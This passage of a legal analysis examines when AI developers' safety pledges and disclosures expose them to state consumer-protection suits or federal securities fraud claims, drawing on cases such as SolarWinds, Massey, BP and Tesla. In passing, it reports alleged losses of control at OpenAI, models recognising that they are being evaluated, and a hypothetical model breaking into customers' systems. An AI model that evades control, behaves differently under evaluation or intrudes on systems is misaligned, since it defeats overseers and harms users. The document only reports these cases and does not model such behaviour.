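California's suit is too recent for a ruling, and no court had tested Texas's allegations when IBTimes UK reported on them. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* called it an open question whether Florida's theories would survive, and noted that product liability law developed around physical goods, not systems whose output changes with every conversation.

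OpenAI will probably call phrases like "core to our mission" puffery. It may also argue that the First Amendment protects some of its statements, as Nike did when an activist sued it under the UCL over its claims about working conditions. Both arguments are weaker for a factual description of monitoring than for a statement of values.

Florida's law itself gives defendants a defence because it does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, the gravest harms the state describes. Florida can respond that it seeks penalties for deception and cites the deaths only as evidence of what the marketing concealed. If a judge disagrees, the state may have to rely on negligence for much of its case.

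OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. That defense fits poorly because ChatGPT generates its own answers, and a claim of false marketing would concern what OpenAI itself wrote.

In California, OpenAI could ask the judge not to decide the case, since state courts have sometimes refused to decide UCL cases that would draw them into complex economic policy. How to monitor a frontier model during training is arguably a question for legislators and technical experts. That argument may limit what a judge orders OpenAI to do, but it gives little reason to avoid deciding whether a company told the truth.

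Politics is a concern, though not a legal defence. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that his campaign was supported by Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. The president doesn't control state enforcers, but they have their own ambitions and allies. Taken together, the suits are harder to dismiss as one party's campaign because Florida and Texas have Republican attorneys general and California has a Democratic one.

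### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC uses the third ground against Colorado's AI law in its proposed policy on accuracy. That argument would be much harder to make against a general ban on deception. A state can ask OpenAI to describe its testing truthfully without asking it to change any model's answers, and nothing in Section 5 requires a company to mislead people.

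In a similar dispute, *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine used their state's consumer law to challenge the marketing of "light" cigarettes. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own requirements about smoking and health on cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court let the claim proceed because a duty not to deceive applies to every business. AI companies have a weaker argument against state claims than the tobacco industry did, since Congress has passed no comparable law for them. Neither an executive order nor the voluntary White House accord can override state consumer law on its own.

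Florida's children's privacy claim, which borrows from COPPA, is a special case because COPPA bars state laws that are inconsistent with it. But in *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court in California held that states may impose liability for the same conduct that COPPA forbids. Florida is outside that court's territory but appears to have drafted its claim with the ruling in mind. The state cites the federal rules to show that the practice is unfair under state law, and it disclaims any federal claim.

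A broad federal AI statute might stop state attorneys general from using their consumer laws against AI companies. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped them from using those laws against misleading airfare advertisements, because Congress had barred the states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress when California sued OpenAI, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The states' suits could depend on whether any final version exempts general consumer laws.

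A federal statute limiting state AI regulation would most threaten the states' more ambitious requests. Texas wants a court-approved evaluator to review every new OpenAI model before Texans can use it, and California wants a judge to change how the company tests its models. Both requests would look a lot like AI regulation to a court, but a penalty for a false statement would not.

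## When does a safety statement mislead investors?

Congress could block the states' suits with an AI statute and still leave federal securities law in place. In a securities case, the promise has to matter to investors rather than customers. Someone buying shares in OpenAI has more reason than a chatbot user to care how the company contains its experimental models, because an escaped agent can lead to lawsuits and delay the next product.

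### What a shareholder must prove

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers omissions that make other statements misleading as well as outright false statements. A shareholder who sues under the rule must prove that:

1. the defendant made a false or misleading statement
2. the statement was material
3. the defendant had scienter
4. the shareholder relied on the statement when buying or selling
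5. the shareholder lost money because of it

Courts judge whether a statement was false when the company made it. If a developer says in March that two people must approve every access to its model weights and drops that rule in June, the March statement was true, but it would be false if the developer repeated it in July.

The leading case on materiality is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, was in merger talks but publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger became public sued the company. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, a court considers both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Even a small chance that a model will cause a very expensive accident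 can therefore be material.

Scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, is often the hardest element to prove. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires shareholders to state facts in their complaint that support a strong inference of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required that inference to be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The act also generally stops shareholders from demanding the company's documents until a judge has let the case proceed, so they usually depend on former employees, leaks or government investigations. Any documents that emerge from the FTC's inquiry or California's case against OpenAI could help them.

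Few shareholders read safety policies, so reliance would be nearly impossible to prove for a large group. But in *Basic* the Court held that when shares trade in an efficient market, where the price reflects public information, a court can presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on the company's public statements. The company can rebut that presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price. A safety statement rarely raises a share price, but shareholders can argue that it kept the price from falling.

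The argument that a statement supported the share price is weaker when the statement is general. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement was, since vague reassurance is less likely to have supported the price, particularly if the later bad news was specific. According to Dechert's *Securities And Derivative Litigation*, a September 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling against the property company Zillow has left federal appeals courts divided over how to compare a company's statement with the later bad news. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

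Finally, the shareholder must connect the loss to the misleading statement. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying too much for a share isn't enough. Shareholders usually make the connection by showing that the share price fell when the truth came out.

### Registration statements and suits by the SEC

Investors have an easier claim when the false statement is in a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material errors in that document even if it made them innocently. Directors and the banks that underwrite the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly.

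| | **Shareholders under Rule 10b-5** | **Buyers under Section 11** | **The SEC** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements covered** | Any public statement connected with trading in the shares | The registration statement | Both |
| **Intent** | Scienter | None needed against the company | Scienter under Rule 10b-5, but negligence is enough for some charges over the sale of securities |
| **Reliance** | Needed, though a court may presume it | Not normally needed | Not needed |
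| **Loss** | The shareholder must show that the misstatement caused it | A formula sets it, and the company can subtract losses with other causes | Not needed |

The Section 11 formula measures the loss from the price the investor paid or the price at which the company first offered the shares, whichever is lower. Someone who pays far above the offer price on the first day of trading can therefore lose a lot of money and recover nothing.

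The SEC can bring a case even if the share price never moved. It can also act on a negligent statement made while selling securities, so it could pursue a developer whose executives believed what they said but never checked whether it was true.

### Opinions and silence

Developers often phrase safety claims as beliefs, as in "We believe our safeguards are adequate." In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong.

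An opinion can still create liability in three ways. The speaker may not believe it. It may contain a false fact, as in "We believe our model is the safest because we tested it for six months" when testing lasted a week. Or it may mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Likewise, if a developer says it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors would reasonably expect that it has tested them and that its own engineers have not reported that they failed.

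*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but many courts apply its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 as well.

Complete silence usually doesn't violate Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored fuel oil had not told investors how new international limits on sulphur could hurt its business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, and one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

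Under Rule 10b-5, a developer that has never discussed its tests can keep quiet about a failed one unless another rule requires disclosure, but a developer that publishes nine good results and withholds a bad tenth has told a half-truth. Section 11 also covers facts that the company had a duty to include in its registration statement but left out.

### Statements written for customers

Most safety pledges appear in policies, system cards and web pages with no mention of shares. The software company SolarWinds used one such page, its "Security Statement", to tell customers about its password rules and how it limited employees' access to its systems. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had put malicious code into one of its products, an attack known as Sunburst. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in 2023.

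Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds on 18 July 2024. Only the claims about the Security Statement survived (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC had alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed, that weak passwords were common and that Brown knew of the problems. If true, these allegations were enough for securities fraud.

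SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers. According to Mondaq's *Latest Developments In The SolarWinds Case*, the judge rejected this because investors could read a public website too. Greenberg Traurig quotes his finding that "false statements on public websites" can support liability. Another law firm, Fenwick, concludes that text drafted for customers can become a securities problem once a company publishes it.

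The claims that failed are just as relevant to AI developers:

- The judge treated general praise of the company's security in blog posts, podcasts and press releases as puffery.
- He found the company's warnings to investors about cyberattacks specific enough.
- He found that its first report of the attack had not misled investors, given how little it knew at the time.
- He rejected what Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) call a novel theory that the law on accounting controls requires companies to protect their computer systems.

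Under the last of these rulings, the SEC can't easily use accounting law to punish a developer for containing its models poorly, so it needs to show that the developer made a misleading statement.

The SEC never proved the surviving claims, because in November 2025 it agreed with the defendants to drop the case permanently. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Shareholders had already settled their suit for $26 million in 2022. The 2024 ruling doesn't bind other judges, but its reasoning fits a page like Anthropic's description of the two-party controls that protect its models. If that description were false, Anthropic could hardly defend itself by arguing that the page was for customers.

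### Warnings about risks that have already happened

A company's warning to investors about what might go wrong can itself mislead them. Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but for more than two years it kept telling investors that someone "may" misuse such data. The SEC alleged that Facebook had presented a known event as hypothetical. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations. This was separate from its $5 billion settlement with the FTC.

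Shareholders sued over the same warnings. Facebook argued that a risk warning concerns the future, and that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it wrote the warnings. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the shareholders on this point in 2023, because Facebook had described improper access as a possibility when it had already occurred. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal without ruling, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision standing.

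In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had found a software flaw that exposed users' data and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. An AI developer could make the same mistake by warning that its models "could" escape a test environment after one already had. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, but those incidents would make such a warning to its private investors hard to defend.

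### What the Vale case adds

The SEC has also used securities law against claims about physical safety. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Vale had assured the public in its sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices and that all its dams had stability certificates. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet recognised standards and had manipulated safety audits to obtain the certificates. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

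Companies write sustainability reports, like frontier safety policies, for a broad audience, and many investors probably never read them. The allegation about certificates matters most for AI because developers have begun to cite outside evaluators. An evaluator's approval would not protect a developer that had hidden the relevant facts from the evaluator.

Vale's dam was also a physical asset, and its failure immediately reduced the company's value, by more than $4 billion according to the SEC. An AI developer might skip a test and suffer no loss. The SEC could still sue, but shareholders would have no damages to claim. In 2024 the SEC also disbanded the task force behind the Vale case, so a similar case is less likely now.

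### Private investors and "AI washing"

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, because shares and convertible notes are securities whether or not they trade on an exchange. Theranos, a private blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from investors before the SEC charged it in 2018 with exaggerating what its machines could do.

Private investors lose two advantages, however. Section 11 doesn't apply, because a private round has no registration statement. They also usually can't rely on an efficient market price, so each must show that the statement influenced its own decision. A large investor may find this easy if it asked about safety before buying, though its contract may say that it relied only on the written terms. The sums involved are large. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, before it sold any shares to the public, according to The Legal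 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

The SEC's cases about AI have mostly concerned "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI does or falsely claiming to have any. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

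The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) presents the three as evidence of continued interest. But two concerned alleged scams in which the trading platform or trading bots weren't real. The third was against GenesisAI, a startup that allegedly invented a customer waiting list for its marketplace of AI models. None of the three concerned whether a real AI system was safe or whether its developer had tested it.

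Private investors have been more active. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that Cornerstone Research counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The plaintiffs accuse companies of exaggerating their AI, hiding its cost or using it to promote their shares. For example, a pension fund sued Apple for allegedly advertising a smarter Siri before it had a working version.

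As of late November 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a leading AI developer over a safety pledge. One obvious reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders until recently. Advocacy groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers on 12 November, but they want to block the development of the companies' models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, and are not suing as investors.

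### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO registration statement, and it filed the public version on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks.

In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but its narrower admissions matter more for a securities case. Anthropic acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company also told investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model.

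In a draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic disclosed that models may recognise that they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also wrote that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and did not say how much it spent. It told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

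These warnings would make it hard for an investor to claim that Anthropic had promised safe models, but they would do less to protect its descriptions of safeguards it already has. Anthropic wrote that it uses strict guardrails and trusted access programmes, which limit certain capabilities to approved users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If one of these guardrails did not exist when the registration statement took effect, Anthropic could be liable under Section 11 even if everyone involved had acted honestly.

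The company seems to have avoided the most obvious version of Facebook's mistake, because it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous models can do. But the passage could still be a half-truth if the company knew about a serious incident and left it out.

Investors also learned who would oversee safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's papers could matter in a lawsuit because they would show which safety problems directors had heard about and when.

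Anthropic published seven drafts of the filing and removed some boasts between them, such as a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The lawyer who compared the drafts for The Legal 500 attributes the cuts to SEC staff, although the agency's comments were not yet public. The SEC's review offers Anthropic no defence in court, because the agency doesn't certify that a registration statement is true.

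The shares were priced at $83 on 18 November and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. They opened at $111.50, Hindustan Times reported, and the company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% above the offering price. The following day they fell 8.5% in a wider sell-off of AI companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). That left them at about $89. Someone who had bought at the opening price was down by a fifth but would recover nothing under the Section 11 formula, because the shares were still above $83.

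### Why a first offering gets no safe harbour

The 1995 act also contains a safe harbour that protects a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, from private suits if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, shareholders must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Forward-looking statements include management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, so the safe harbour probably covers a promise about how a developer will release its models.

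Congress's safe harbor for forecasts excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that investors have no record of a new company's forecasts to judge it by, while the company has a strong incentive to sound optimistic. Anthropic therefore has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution" for its registration statement. Under this doctrine, a specific warning alongside a forecast can keep the forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. General warnings aren't enough, and no warning protects a false statement about the present.

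### Could Anthropic's shareholders lose their day in court?

The SEC used to, in effect, keep companies from going public if they required shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration. It dropped that policy on 17 September 2025, as Mondaq's *IPO Claims Moving From Courtroom To Conference Room* explains. SpaceX, which owns xAI, became the first major company to go public with such a requirement when it listed in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC’s New*.

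Under SpaceX's bylaws, Rule 10b-5 claims should end up in arbitration in Houston, while Section 11 claims would ordinarily go to a Texas business court. National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that shareholders must bring their claims individually in either place. The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of forum. Someone who lost $2,000 has little reason to bring a case that costs millions of dollars, so a false safety statement about xAI's models might never lead to a serious private claim.

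No one appears to have reported a similar clause at Anthropic. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and many lawyers read Delaware's 2025 amendment to its corporate law as barring mandatory arbitration of such claims. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which has been more open to such clauses. Neither kind of clause can stop the SEC from suing.

### A worked example: the promise to pace

On the day of the listing, Anthropic published a message from Dario Amodei, who wrote, "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He promised to take as long as the company needed to be confident that the systems were safe and would stay under human control, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

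Suppose in May 2027 Anthropic's safety team asks for six more weeks to test a new model. Executives refuse because a competitor is about to release a model, and Anthropic releases its own on schedule. In July the model breaks into customers' systems, a newspaper publishes the team's request, and Anthropic's shares fall 20%. An investor who bought shares in December 2026 sues under Rule 10b-5.

The investor could not use Section 11, since Amodei's message was not part of the registration statement. People who bought in the offering itself would have a further problem, because they had agreed to pay $83 before he published the message and so could not have relied on it.

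#### Was the promise false in November?

The refusal in May does not prove that Amodei's statement was misleading when he wrote it. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company commits fraud if it sells a security while secretly intending not to honour its terms. By that reasoning, the investor would have to show that Amodei did not mean what he wrote or knew of facts that made it misleading. A release schedule from November 2026 that allowed no delay for safety testing would be strong evidence, while an email from the following May would show only that the company changed its mind.

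The wording also helps Anthropic because the promise depends on the company's own confidence. Executives could say they were confident in May despite the safety team's doubts, and under *Omnicare* the investor would have to show that they weren't or that they had no reasonable basis for confidence. The sentence about business pressure is less flexible, because an internal message citing a competitor's launch as the reason for refusing would directly contradict it.

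Later statements could be easier to challenge. If Amodei told investors in June that the safety team had received all the time it asked for, he would be making a false statement about the past, and investors who bought after that would have a much stronger case.

#### Did it matter to investors?

Anthropic would argue that investors already knew from its registration statement that testing might not keep up with new models and that frequent releases drove revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the filing as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did. On that reading, a careful investor would not have taken the listing-day message as a promise to slow down alone. An investor could answer that Amodei wrote the message after the filing and introduced his promise with the words "to state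 it unequivocally".

Anthropic could also argue that nobody paid more for its shares because of the promise, since slower releases usually mean less revenue. The investor would then need an economist to show that the promise kept the share price up by making expensive accidents or government restrictions seem less likely.

#### Could the investor prove scienter?

The investor's case would depend largely on what Amodei knew in November. Minutes of the safety and risk committee might show this, but the investor could not demand them until the case survived a motion to dismiss. Share sales might help show a motive, since the founders can sell some of their shares after the company reports its first-quarter results. If a founder sold heavily in June, after overruling the safety team and before the public knew, a judge might find the inference of fraud more convincing. Those sales would still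 be better evidence of the founder's intent in June than in the previous November.

Anthropic would probably also claim the safe harbour, arguing that it had finished selling shares to the public when Amodei spoke. The investor would answer that a message about the listing, on the day of the listing, was clearly connected with the offering. If Anthropic won that argument and had attached suitable warnings, the promise would be protected. If it won but had not attached them, the investor would have to prove that Amodei knew the promise was false, and recklessness would not be enough.

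#### What caused the loss?

By December the investor could probably rely on an efficient market, though courts have doubted that the market for a newly listed share is efficient in its first days. The investor would still have to explain the 20% fall. Some of it might reflect a sell-off across the AI industry, like the one on Anthropic's second day of trading, and some might reflect the cost of the accident. The investor would argue that the accident was the risk the promise had concealed, and Anthropic would answer that its filing had warned of that risk.

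## When is a safety pledge too vague or aspirational to enforce?

A court can at least compare Amodei's promise to pace development with what Anthropic did. Many safety statements don't allow that comparison, and a company sued over one will usually call it puffery. If the judge agrees, any claim based on that statement usually fails before the company has to hand over documents.

American judges developed the defence for salesmen. In *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918), the buyer of a vacuum-cleaner business complained that the seller had exaggerated how well the machines worked. Judge Learned Hand wrote that there is some talk "which no sensible man takes seriously". But he held that a jury should consider the seller's claim that nobody had yet put the machines on the market, because that was a plain matter of fact.

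Judges usually defend the rule on two grounds. They assume that people discount boasts and so are not deceived by them. They also doubt that anyone could prove a boast false, since no measurement would show whether a company is "deeply committed" to safety. A further, practical concern is that nearly every company praises its own integrity, so without the rule any scandal could become a fraud case.

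Scholars object that judges are guessing what people believe when they dismiss a claim as puffery. Judges normally do this before hearing any evidence about how investors or customers understood the words. Law professor Stefan Padfield made the point in the title of a 2008 article, *Is Puffery Material to Investors? Maybe We Should Ask Them*. Companies also pay for slogans, presumably because they expect them to have some effect.

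Surveys have their own problems, since a respondent who says integrity matters may never have bought a share for that reason. But the criticism is stronger for AI, because judges have dealt with car dealers' boasts for a century and have much less experience of what the public takes "aligned" or "safe" to mean.

### Fact, intention and aspiration

Suppose a developer publishes three sentences about the risk that its models could help someone make a biological weapon:

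- "We test every model with outside biologists."
- "We will test our next model with outside biologists."
- "We strive to set the standard for biological safety."

The claim about every model is a statement of present fact, so it is either true or false when the developer makes it. The developer's records should show whether it was true.

The promise about the next model is a statement of intention. An English judge wrote in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and American courts largely agree. As with Amodei's promise, a court would ask whether the developer meant what it said at the time, not whether it later changed its mind.

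A pledge to strive to set the standard is an aspiration. A developer can strive and still fail, so failure is little evidence that the pledge was misleading. A claimant would need to show that the company wasn't trying at all, or that it knew of facts that made the hope unrealistic.

Companies often combine a commitment and a factual claim in one sentence. For example, "We remain committed to our round-the-clock monitoring" expresses a commitment but also implies that the monitoring exists. A lawyer looking for a case would set aside the commitment and check whether the company monitors around the clock.

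### Three cases that investors lost

The health insurer Cigna bought a Medicare business in 2012. It told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules, and its ethics code included a responsibility to act with integrity. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the federal Medicare agency sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures. In January 2016 the agency stopped it from enrolling Medicare members, and shareholders sued.

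In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Judge Cabranes wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that Cigna's ethics code was "a textbook example" of puffery. The line about policies and procedures sounds more factual, but he found Cigna's statements "tentative and generic", partly because the company had surrounded them with warnings about how complex the rules were.

Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that the same court had allowed investors to sue in 2014. Jinkosolar had described its pollution equipment and said that its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. A developer's statement that it has "processes for evaluating models" is like Cigna's statements, while a statement that two people must approve every access to its model weights is closer to Jinkosolar's.

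Later judges have not treated every ethics code as immaterial to investors. When investors challenged what Signet Jewelers' codes said about protection from harassment, the company cited *Singh*, but the judge held that *Singh* had not changed the law on materiality, according to Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in reading *Singh* narrowly.

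Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by deception. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company found that he had broken the code, and the share price fell. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the shareholders' claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and so not "objectively verifiable", as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit ethics code violations insufficient state securities law claim* (2017).

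An ethics code sets a standard for how employees should behave without claiming that they all meet it. Frontier safety policies contain some similar aspirational language, but they also describe tests the company runs and conditions for releasing a model. The Hewlett-Packard ruling gives those descriptions much less protection than the aspirational language.

Tesla's investors sued over statements that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. Musk called the cars "absurdly safe" and the Autopilot system "superhuman". In 2024 the trial judge found such statements too vague to verify, according to the extracts in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*. The finding is debatable for "superhuman", since one can compare Autopilot's crash rate with that of human drivers.

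Tesla won again on appeal, but for different reasons. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges did not rely on puffery at all. They held that the investors had failed to show the statements were false:

- **Safety:** Tesla told drivers to stay fully attentive, so Musk was claiming only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it.
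- **Capability:** Musk called the system "capable of zero intervention drives", but he also said that he still had to intervene.
- **Timing:** At least half of Musk's predictions about full autonomy were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that he didn't believe them.

The investors also failed to link Musk's close involvement in engineering to anything he had learned that contradicted his statements. Mealey's reported in January 2026 that the panel had refused to rehear the case (*9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Although the decision is not binding precedent, it suggests that a developer's optimistic forecasts would be hard to attack without internal documents showing that the speaker knew otherwise.

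### Two cases that survived

Two miners at Massey Energy, a large American coal company, died in a fire in January 2006, and a subsidiary's mine became the subject of criminal and civil cases. Massey then repeatedly told investors that it put safety first. In 2007 its chief executive, Don Blankenship, said that Massey performed better on safety than the industry and had programmes that "far exceed the law". Massey also reported that its rate of injuries causing lost work time was falling every year.

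In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. The Southern District of West Virginia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* sets out investors' allegations about the company's real record: it had the worst fatality rate in the country, and in 2009 inspectors issued 202 citations for serious violations at Upper Big Branch alone and shut down parts of the mine 54 times.

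Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the case in March 2012, ruling that the investors had plausibly alleged false and material statements. Anyone could check Massey's claims about industry performance against inspection records. That made it harder to treat the accompanying "safety first" statements as too vague to enforce, especially since Massey had said in a press release that the phrase was "not just a slogan". The company's new owner later settled the case for $265 million.

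BP also spent years reassuring investors after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, recommended safety reforms. BP accepted them and promised a new safety management system. Then in April 2010 its Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

Twelve statements in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* survived a first ruling in 2012, according to Ellison (2013). Several concerned BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, its ability to contain a spill, or how fast oil was escaping. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had twice told investors that the company was "making good progress" on the recommendations. "Good progress" would be vague on its own, but the panel had published a list to measure it against. Under the judge's approach, as summarised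 in Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas offers guidance as to the types of representations*, optimistic statements without "specific facts" cannot support a claim, and neither can predictions unless the company words them as guarantees.

The investors then added claims about the new safety system, and Judge Keith Ellison let some proceed. BP had said the system governed how it managed "every BP project, site, operation and facility". The investors alleged that it didn't cover rigs BP leased from contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon, and that Hayward knew this. Six of BP's seven wells in the Gulf in early 2010 involved contractors' rigs.

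A developer could make the same mistake by announcing that its safety framework covers "all our models" while exempting those it uses only internally. California's suit against OpenAI concerns such models, but it is based on what the company said about oversight and monitoring.

BP's statements also changed over time. In 2007 and 2008 BP expressed its intent and described early implementation, according to the Southern District of Texas's (2014) summary of the investors' claims. By 2010 it was reporting that implementation was "80% complete", which is a claim of fact. Progress reports on a safety pledge may therefore be riskier for a company than the pledge itself.

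Investors suing BP overcame the puffery defence, but in 2014 Ellison refused to let those who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group. His reason was that their method of calculating losses didn't separate investors who would have bought anyway from those who wouldn't. BP paid $175 million to settle with investors who had bought after the explosion.

### What separates the winning claims from the losing ones

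Specific wording matters most. In a separate case over spills from BP's Alaska pipelines, the Ninth Circuit accepted investors' claims about almost every statement they challenged, including one about compliance with environmental law. The exception was the chief executive's general remark about "world class" leak detection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*.

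In a case about a 2015 oil spill, another appeals court dismissed a pipeline company's "commitment to safety" as corporate cheerleading. Shearman & Sterling's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Action* adds that the court treated the company's goals and outlines of procedures the same way. A safety policy that only outlines a process may therefore be little easier to enforce than a slogan.

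Repetition can help show that a subject mattered to investors. Massey discussed safety in its annual reports, press releases and investor presentations, so it could hardly argue that it expected investors to ignore those statements. But repeating a vague phrase doesn't make it possible to verify, and the Tesla suit failed even though Musk made his predictions frequently.

Contrary facts that executives already knew can help prove both falsity and scienter, but they are of little use if the statement is too vague to contradict. Cigna, for example, won even though it was receiving notices from its regulator while it praised integrity.

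A recent crisis gives people a reason to take a company's reassurances seriously. Someone deciding whether to keep Massey shares after the 2006 deaths would have wanted to know whether the mines had become safer. But Hewlett-Packard's ethics code was still too general to enforce, even though the company had also had a recent scandal. A crisis seems to make a reassurance more enforceable mainly when the company claims to have fixed something specific. This matters for OpenAI's statements since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Saying that it has "strengthened safeguards" would carry fairly little legal risk, but naming a new control and saying that it now covers every test would carry more.

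### How Goldman Sachs won after losing on puffery

A claim based on a general statement can survive the puffery defence and still fail later. Goldman Sachs had told investors that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped design it. Goldman's shares fell about 13% on the day of the accusation.

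Shareholders sued, and in 2012 the trial judge refused to dismiss the statements as puffery. To sue as a group, the shareholders also needed the *Basic* presumption of reliance, which Goldman tried to rebut.

The shareholders argued that the statements had kept the price from falling, and they measured the effect by the 13% drop. In 2021 the Supreme Court warned that this reasoning becomes weaker when there is a "mismatch" between a general statement and a specific revelation. Its example was a company that says it has faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. The bad earnings may lower the price even if no one had paid more because of the earlier remark.

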